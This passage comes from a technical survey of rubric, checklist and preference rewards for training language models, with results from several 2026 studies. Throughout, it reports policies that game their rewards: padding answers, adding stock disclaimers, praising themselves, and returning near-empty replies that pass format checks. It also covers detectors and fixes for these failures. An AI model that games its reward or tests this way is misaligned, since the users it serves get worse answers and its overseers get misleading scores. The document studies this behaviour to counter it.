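R = [Σ w_k · g_k (positive weights) + Σ |w_k| · (1 − g_k) (negative weights)] / Σ |w_k|,

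where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something to avoid, so a response earns those points by not containing it.

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct diagnosis, 3 for a risk factor and −2 for any false statement, and the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response with only the diagnosis scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A response that adds the risk factor and a false statement scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. The second response scores higher because the points are summed, and the 3 points for the risk factor outweigh the 2-point penalty for the false statement.

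Rubrics and checklists have an advantage over IF-RLVR because their criteria can describe what the user wanted to know. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would fail almost any criterion about the content of an explanation.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that preference training with checklists improved both a model's compliance with instructions and the judged quality of its answers. They derived a checklist from each instruction, scored responses against it, and used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks tested. It gained 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test compliance with detailed instructions, and 3 on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares whole answers.

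A rubric can also contain surface constraints. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer it (mostly between 1 and 4 years). The 16 criteria call for that age range and a brief, direct statement, but also for the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors.

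### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, marked the same responses against the same rubrics. Any gap between the panel's marks and the training judge's marks therefore comes from the judges.

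Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical / science | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

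With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept increasing after the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credits on the medical prompts, so the problem is not limited to the smallest model.

The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy still ended above its starting score, but the later training undid about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.316.

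The judges made three kinds of error in similar proportions. In 36 per cent of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the response met only some of several required parts. In 35 per cent, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made the three kinds in almost the same proportions.

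The panel is a better check on GPT-4o-mini than on GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of responses marked by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been correct.

A developer without such a panel can look for the turning point in the policy's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to cover the rubric's points without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. The method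 can't detect a defect that the rubric omits, because it measures only how close the policy has come to rubric-guided writing.

### When the criteria are met and the answer is worse

A stronger judge did not prevent the other failure, in which a response meets more of the criteria but serves the user less well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. Without the rubric, the panel gave these average ratings out of 7:

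| Dimension | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, since about 90 per cent of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of criteria met for including something from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share met for avoiding something fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

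The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The share met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, but the safety rating fell slightly. A stock sentence can satisfy such a criterion without making the rest of the answer safer.

Part of the fall in ratings comes from how the researchers instructed the panel. They told it to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer, which favours the original model. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so a longer answer can lose points even if each claim is as reliable as before. As responses to a prompt met more presence criteria, the proportion of false claims hardly changed, but the number tended to rise, so readers of the longer answers still encounter more of them.

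The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the same training lowered overall quality only from 4.64 to 4.41. It also varied across the four main runs. The science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B came closest to matching its original model, but won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons on overall quality. The researchers trained each configuration only once and had no people rate the answers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

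### Reproducing the fault with a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

biased reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen surface feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and praise of the response itself. The researchers tested each one on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

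The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, where the biased reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The researchers then tested whether a feature's link with good answers predicted when exploitation began. They measured this link over the first 60 steps as an odds ratio, where 1 means no association and below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

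| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Models began exploiting a feature late in training when that feature was more common in poor answers. One explanation is that as a model improves at the task, it produces more of the features that accompany good answers and fewer of the others. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a short trial run can miss a fault that appears hundreds of steps later.

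Training with the biased rewards lowered the IFBench score from 31.7 to between 23.7 and 27.3, whereas training on the rubric alone raised it to 33.3. But the policy that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the original model's 10.3, so a general comparison by a judge model would not have revealed the problem.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bias bonus. Its best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates were off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read responses one step at a time, each failed to detect it in three runs. The test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms, because all six runs contained exploitation. Developers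 also still have to fix the problem themselves.

### Rubric Dropout

Rubric Dropout makes a single trick less dependable by removing a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all responses to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

Let d_k be how far a response's mark on criterion k lies above its group's average, so that its full lead is u = Σ w_k · d_k. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the lead has

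mean = (1 − f) · u and variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² · d_k².

Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points and f is 0.5. Both then lead by 2 on average. The variance is 4 if the full lead comes from one criterion, but only 1 if four criteria contribute one point each, so the reward is noisier for a response that depends on one trick. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition about why the method works, not as an established explanation.

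They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, again using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the models on two tests with different rubrics, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The table shows averages for this model over steps 400 to 600.

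| Measure | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medical score from the stronger judge | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical criteria wrongly credited | 40.4 | 37.2 |
| Science score from the stronger judge | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science criteria wrongly credited | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Removing 60 per cent of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished the responses gave an even lower score of 27.0.

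Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria together. This raised the largest model's medical score by another 0.8 points and its science score by another 1.5.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without. The two peaks were close, so a developer who can afford a stronger judge could get much of dropout's benefit by stopping training early.

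The gains are also less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers ran almost every setting only once. They trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50 per cent dropout, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1. The model without dropout scored 23.2, so one run was 3.0 points higher and the other 0.1 lower. Dropout also only removes criteria at random, so it cannot supply one that the rubric never contained.

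### RubricArmor

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find missing criteria before training starts. It has one language model write a rubric and then write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia.

A verifier first confirms that the bad answer earns full marks under the rubric. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, then decides whether the claimed defect is present and serious. If it is, a repair agent revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no change.

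The test used pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Across nine test sets, four of them from RM-Bench, the repaired rubrics picked the better response in 77.1 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. The number of criteria barely grew, so most of the improvement seems to come from making them more exact.

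The repaired rubrics also produced better policies. GRPO with these rubrics on 2,000 real user queries raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.9 to 33.6 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent after training with the unrepaired rubrics. Without the length correction, the repaired rubrics raised the win rate from 27.7 to 39.6 per cent, but much of that larger gain probably reflects longer answers. Even the unrepaired rubrics raised the length-corrected scores of all three models tested, whereas IF-RLVR had lowered Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score.

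These runs may have been too short for over-optimisation to appear. They lasted about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 queries in batches of 128), while quality in the 8-billion-parameter runs without Rubric Dropout peaked only after 200 or more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues say their evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect.

The same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it cannot recognise may survive every round. An attack counts only if it seriously damages the answer, so moderate padding could get through. Even a repaired rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly during training.

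### Removed or moved?

The change in response length shows that rubrics can replace one form of overfitting with another. Policies trained with IF-RLVR often met the constraints by leaving out content. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rewarded content but gave little weight to accuracy and concision, and the policy trained on them wrote longer answers with more false claims. In both cases, the policies improved on what earned the most reward and got worse on what earned little or none.

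A more balanced rubric may narrow the gap. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, compared with 8.6 per cent in the rubrics used for training. When the panel compared the original and trained models, its verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5 per cent of HealthBench prompts but on only 27.8 per cent of the prompts with RubricHub rubrics. The prompts also differed, so the balance of criteria may not explain the higher agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this directly by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalise specific faults, but they have not yet trained a policy that way.

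## Can the reward be changed so that quality still counts?

Researchers have made quality count by adding other signals to the programmatic check, such as a preference model's score, a judge model's verdict or the likelihood of the answer given the request. In direct comparisons, policies trained this way kept most or all of their starting quality but usually met fewer constraints than policies trained with plain IF-RLVR. Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on models that could already follow instructions. It doesn't test preference training, although some of the rewards include a model trained on preferences.

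### Adding a preference score

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the check and added a score from Tülu 3's reward model. If V is the reward from the check and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0.

With a single constraint, a response that passes the check gets a reward of 2 if the reward model scores it above 7 and 0.5 otherwise. A response that fails the check gets 0, however good it is. The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score.

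| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Check alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Check and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward reduced the drop on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.2 points to 1.9, but it also reduced the gain on IFBench from 19.1 points to 4.5. Pyatkin and colleagues report only one threshold and one set of bonuses, so a better balance may be possible.

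This rule does not change the advantages in the earlier group of eight responses, where the only two that passed the check were almost empty. Those two now earn 0.5 instead of 1, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which has also halved, so their advantage is still +1.73 and that of the full answers is still −0.58.

The rule makes a difference once a full answer also passes the check. If the reward model scores that answer above 7 and the two empty responses below 7, the full answer gets an advantage of +2.50 and each empty response gets +0.19. If the check were the only reward, all three would get +1.29. The combined reward depends on the policy sometimes writing a good answer that meets the constraint, and on the reward model, which may favour length or formatting.

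### Adding a judge model

*IFDECORATOR* rewards a response only if it is useful. Suppose a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A policy can pass a simple format check by returning "<<title>>". To prevent this, a judge model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) infers the user's intent and checks whether the response fulfills it. The response earns 1 if it passes this intent check and every other check, and 0 otherwise.

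A reward this strict would give all eight responses in the earlier group a zero, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. The method therefore also selects training prompts by difficulty. One model adds constraints to an instruction until another model's pass rate falls within a set range.

The researchers counted shortcuts with trap prompts that played no part in the reward. These prompts invite known tricks, such as copying a placeholder or repeating a letter to reach a word count. The intent check reduced the policy's use of such tricks from 14.53 to 7.60 per cent of trap prompts. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.6 to 83.7, while its average on 12 general benchmarks barely changed, from 67.0 to 67.2. Those scores reflect the new prompts as well as the new reward.

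*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to check other constraints, such as those on style and content. The code and the model each give a score of 1 if the response meets all the constraints they check and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

A language model wrote many of the training constraints by reading existing answers and listing conditions that each answer already met. The resulting 22,000 instructions have 6.2 constraints each on average, and about 78 per cent of the constraints need the judge.

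Peng and colleagues tested each part of the reward on the SFT version of Tülu 3, which had not yet gone through preference training. CFBench, one of their tests, uses checklists to cover a wide range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Judge for style, content and similar constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
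| Code only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Removing the judge cut the CFBench score from 72.0 to 59.0, four points below the starting model, although IFEval was still higher than before training. IF-RLVR showed a larger version of this trade-off. Removing the code checks cut IFEval from 84.5 to 76.2 but slightly raised CFBench. The judge therefore contributed more broadly, probably because most of the constraints needed it. The code checks were still useful because language models are poor at checking lengths and keywords.

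The full reward also raised the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. But the released Tülu 3, after DPO and its own RLVR stage, scored 39.9 in the same comparison. The SFT model had a lot of room to improve, so this result doesn't show that the reward would preserve quality already gained from preference training. When training started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

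Judges also take a lot of compute. QwQ-32B occupied eight GPUs as the judge, and computing rewards took about 80 per cent of each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ's verdicts, and it needed only one GPU. With this smaller judge, the policy scored 80.0 on IFEval and 70.0 on CFBench.

### Using likelihood in place of a judge

Yoon and colleagues developed CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which protects quality without a judge. They began with the probability of a response y given both the request x and the constraint c. By Bayes' rule,

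p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The p(c | y, x) term measures whether the response meets the constraint, and the programmatic check stands in for it. The other term, which plain IF-RLVR leaves out, is the likelihood of the response given the request alone. For example, "No. 0 1 2 3 4" meets the constraint but would be a very unlikely response to the request alone.

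To estimate the missing term, they used the same average log-likelihood per token as in their comparison of OLMo 3 checkpoints. This time it comes from the frozen copy of the starting policy that training already uses for the KL penalty:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)).

Here |y| is the number of tokens and π_ref is the frozen copy. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

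Rewarding likelihood directly creates a new shortcut. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus that grew with ℓ, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The share of distinct two-token sequences in its responses fell from 71 to 18 per cent, and quality ended even lower than under plain IF-RLVR.

### Two reference answers and three regions

CALIF avoids this by rewarding likelihood only within limits. Before training, the starting policy answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without it. The frozen copy scores how likely each answer is given the request alone. Let ℓ₀ be the score of the answer written with the constraint and ℓ₁ the score of the answer written without it. The reward for a new response depends on where its score falls relative to ℓ₀ and ℓ₁.

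| Score of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| below ℓ₀ | the check's reward |
| from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | the check's reward, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The lower limit, ℓ₀, withholds the bonus from responses that fit the request less well than the starting model's constrained answer. The upper limit, ℓ₁, removes any benefit from text more predictable than a natural answer. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no response earns a bonus, including those above ℓ₁.

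Suppose that ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9 for a question whose answer must contain exactly five numbers. The scores below are illustrative.

| Response | Score | Passes the check? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. 0 1 2 3 4" | −5.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| Full explanation with five numbers | −1.2 | yes | 1.1 |
| One sentence repeated many times, with five numbers | −0.4 | yes | 0 |
| Full explanation without numbers | −1.1 | no | 0 |

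A bonus of 0.1 makes little difference in some groups. If two thin responses and one full answer pass while five full answers fail, the full answer that passes gets an advantage of +1.42 and the thin ones get +1.22.

The effect is much larger when all eight responses pass. If two are full answers with the bonus and six are thin, the full answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the thin ones get −0.58. Plain IF-RLVR would give all eight an advantage of zero. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, so when the responses differ only in the bonus, a tiny bonus has the same effect as a large one. This may explain why quality held up at every bonus size that Yoon and colleagues tested, from 0.001 to 1.

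### What CALIF gains and gives up

CALIF is the reward that Yoon and colleagues used as a control for their five IF-RLVR runs.

| Average over five settings | Before | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction on IFBench (%) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Response quality (out of 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality where a failed check became a pass | – | −2.05 | −0.28 |
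| Change in quality where the check passed both times | – | −1.26 | +0.01 |

CALIF preserved quality but raised constraint satisfaction by only 7.7 points, less than half of IF-RLVR's 18.0. Part of that gap doesn't matter, because some of the extra answers that passed under IF-RLVR were nearly worthless. In the earlier example about preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, the CALIF policy put the required marks in front of each term and kept the definitions. Its answer passed the check and scored 6 for quality, compared with 1 for the IF-RLVR policy's answer.

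When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two policies' responses, it chose CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 cases and IF-RLVR's in 222. In the rest, it judged them tied or its choice changed with the order of presentation. On three benchmarks with rubrics, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons. Scores for semantic requirements on ComplexBench rose in all five settings, but the average utility score barely changed (57.6 compared with 57.7). CALIF therefore seems to have improved compliance without making the answers less useful.

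The researchers tested the parts of the reward on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Direct bonus for likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
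| IF-RLVR with a KL penalty 50 times stronger | 23.00 | 3.98 | – |

Without the lower limit, a thin response earns the same bonus as a full answer, and the result is much like IF-RLVR. Without the upper limit, responses become longer and worse. The stronger KL penalty restored quality but left almost no gain in constraint satisfaction, because it penalizes every move away from the starting model, including those needed to meet the constraint.

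Each limit normally depends on one sampled answer, which could make it unreliable. Yoon and colleagues therefore estimated the limits from eight answers of each kind and tried both a narrower and a wider region. Quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04, and constraint satisfaction was similar or slightly higher.

The method still relies on the starting model answering requests well. An answer that is better than the starting model's may miss the bonus if it is also less predictable. Some constraints cause a similar problem. If the starting model ignores an instruction to write every tenth word in French, its answer will be quite likely given the request alone, so ℓ₀ will be high. A response that obeys the instruction would probably fall below that limit, which may be one reason CALIF improves constraint satisfaction less.

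### Likelihood compared with a judge

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood region with a quality score from a judge model. A response that earned some reward from the check received the 0.1 bonus if it scored above that judge's average. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraint satisfaction | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B, thinking: constraint satisfaction | Qwen3-4B, thinking: quality |
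|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF met more constraints than the judges in all four comparisons, but the judges produced higher quality in three. The judges used the same prompt as the final evaluation. Of the nine measures from other benchmarks, CALIF beat both judges on all of them for Tülu 3 and on six for Qwen3-4B.

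These results make CALIF a reasonable alternative to a judge, especially as it needs at most one extra pass through a model that training already keeps in memory. But its designers ran the comparison, and only on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Making content part of the constraints

Another approach is to write constraints that describe what the answer must contain. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIFT-Train, 34,258 tasks that each ask for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. Each constraint in an outlined task applies to one section. In one example about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must discuss the event's significance and origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, checks the content, and code checks the rest.

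For tasks with an outline, the reward is

0.1 · (share of structure constraints met) + 0.9 · (share of all other constraints met).

Goldstein and colleagues call the 90 per cent "content", but it also covers word counts, language, capital letters and emoji. They argue that a response which satisfies only the formatting constraints earns almost nothing, but this depends on the mix of constraints. If the hockey document consisted of the history section alone, a few meaningless German words with "tournament" three times would earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A full answer that met every constraint would earn 1, so GRPO would still have a difference in reward to train on, whereas a check of form alone would give both responses full marks.

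Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on LIFT-Train and, for comparison, on IFTrain, the programmatic constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues. The table gives scores after 180 steps. LIFT-Bench is the test set that accompanies LIFT-Train.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
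| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

With IFTrain, the median length of responses to validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. At step 390, 38 per cent of responses had fewer than 30 words and earned a reward of at least 0.8. No response did so with LIFT-Train, and the median length stayed between 389 and 534 words.

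LIFT-Train prevented the collapse in length, but it gained less than one point on each of IFBench, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. The two datasets differ in their topics and in the length of answer they call for, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. To make the tasks more alike, Goldstein and colleagues also trained on LIFT-Train prompts without outlines. Length did not collapse in that case either, although the topics still differed.

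Limiting each constraint to a section also makes judging easier. On 305 human-labelled examples, the judge wrongly accepted 68 of 78 failures when given the whole document, but 45 when given only the relevant part. The judge is still lenient, and Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o-mini suggest that a policy could learn to exploit such leniency in a long training run.

### When one component decides the ranking

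Adding signals to a reward does not guarantee that each one counts. Suppose a reward adds a programmatic check, worth 0 or 1, to a reward model's score, which varies by 10 points within a group of responses. The reward model's score will determine almost every ranking. Equal weights do not prevent this, because GRPO depends on differences between the responses' total rewards.

The same thing can happen among the criteria of a single rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) studies judges that score a criterion by the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". The paper defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. When a judge is very confident about one criterion, that criterion has a large gain and so more influence.

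The following scores are illustrative. Response A meets two criteria and response B meets one.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, meets 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.67 |
| Response B, meets 3 | −2 | −2 | 8 | 1.33 |

B ranks higher, although the judge correctly recognised which criteria each response met. The gains are 4, 4 and 10, so criterion 3 outweighs the other two together. Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward into three parts:

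R_A − R_B = base signal + gain imbalance + residual.

The base signal is what the difference between A and B would be if every criterion had the average gain of 6. A meets one more criterion than B, so the base signal is 6/3 = 2. The imbalance compares each gain with that average. The gains for A's two criteria are each 2 below it and the gain for B's is 4 above it, so the imbalance is (−2 − 2 − 4)/3 = −2.67. The residual covers variation in the judge's scores among responses with the same true status, which is zero here. The total is −0.67, which puts B ahead.

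Fan and colleagues tried giving every criterion the same gain, but this made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, they equalised the gains using the true labels in the PointRubric dataset, and the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. Equalising divides each score by its criterion's gain, so a small gain magnifies any error in the score.

Their own method limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it sorts all the scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each cluster as a limit, and moves any score outside the two limits to the nearer one. In the example, the limits are −2 and 2. B's score of 8 becomes 2, which lowers B's average to −0.67, below A's. Clipping can fail in a group this small. If B's score were 18 instead of 8, it would form the high cluster by itself and no scores would change.

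On PointRubric's training split, clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.2 per cent with Mistral-7B and from 84.9 to 85.4 per cent with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B. Using the stronger judge therefore helped more than clipping did. On the test split, clipping with the stronger judge ranked 81.0 per cent of groups correctly, slightly below the 81.6 per cent for plain averaging.

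Clipping made a larger difference when the scores served as a training reward. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, repeating each run with three random seeds. A critic model then scored the policies on WritingBench. The average score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with plain averaging and 52.2 with clipping.

Other proposals change how criteria combine or how much each one counts. Fan and colleagues describe RLVR², which uses the judge's scores only to rank the responses on each criterion, then combines these rankings with a Bradley-Terry model. They also tested weights that a small network learned from labelled rankings. These weights improved the results in nine of ten settings, whereas the dataset's official importance weights made them worse in four.

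In all these ranking tests, the correct order depends on how many criteria a response meets. Better aggregation can make the reward follow the rubric more closely, but it cannot make up for a rubric that leaves out accuracy or concision.

### Combining preference and rubric rewards for images

The most direct evidence from human users comes from image generation. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. When they optimised FLUX.2-dev, an image model, against a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. This over-optimisation involved a model trained on preferences and no programmatic check.

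They therefore added two rubric rewards. One measures how much of the requested content appears in the image. The other penalises unwanted additions, but only for prompts that call for a strict reading. Someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may be happy to see flowers beside it, so the penalty doesn't apply to that prompt.

Each reward is rescaled by its own mean and standard deviation before the rewards are added, which keeps a reward with a wide range from dominating the sum. Ban and colleagues report that a simple weighted average gave worse results.

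They also used a judge model to look for known exploits, such as garbled text that nobody requested or a photorealistic image where the user wanted a cartoon. If the judge finds one, any positive preference reward for that image becomes zero. A rescaled preference reward of +1.5 would drop to 0, while one of −0.4 would stay the same. An image without an exploit gets no bonus, so the policy cannot raise its reward just by avoiding these exploits.

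Arena users compared the trained models' images without knowing which model had made them. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of comparisons with the original model. Ideogram-4's rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to about 53 per cent. The margin of error is roughly 13 points for each trained model, so the second gain is less certain. Arena users had also supplied the votes that trained the reward model, so the ratings show that Ban and colleagues' training pleased this group of users, which is weaker evidence of quality than an independent test would provide.

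## Can a reward model be corrected by reweighting or adding training pairs?

Adding training pairs can correct a reward model's preference for some surface features, but it can also overcorrect and make the model disagree with people more. Reweighting can help only if the data already contain conflict pairs. Changes to the loss have brought modest gains, though in one case they reduced accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Training a judge to find the differences that matter improved its accuracy on both ordinary and style-controlled tests. Most of these results concern preference training, and the rest come from reinforcement learning that uses preference labels or reward models rather than programmatic checks. They provide little evidence on whether a corrected model still rewards a surface feature when the user asks for it.

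### Adding pairs that differ in one trait

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how strongly five traits influence preference models: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each trait, they used 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that side effects of rewriting would occur in both.

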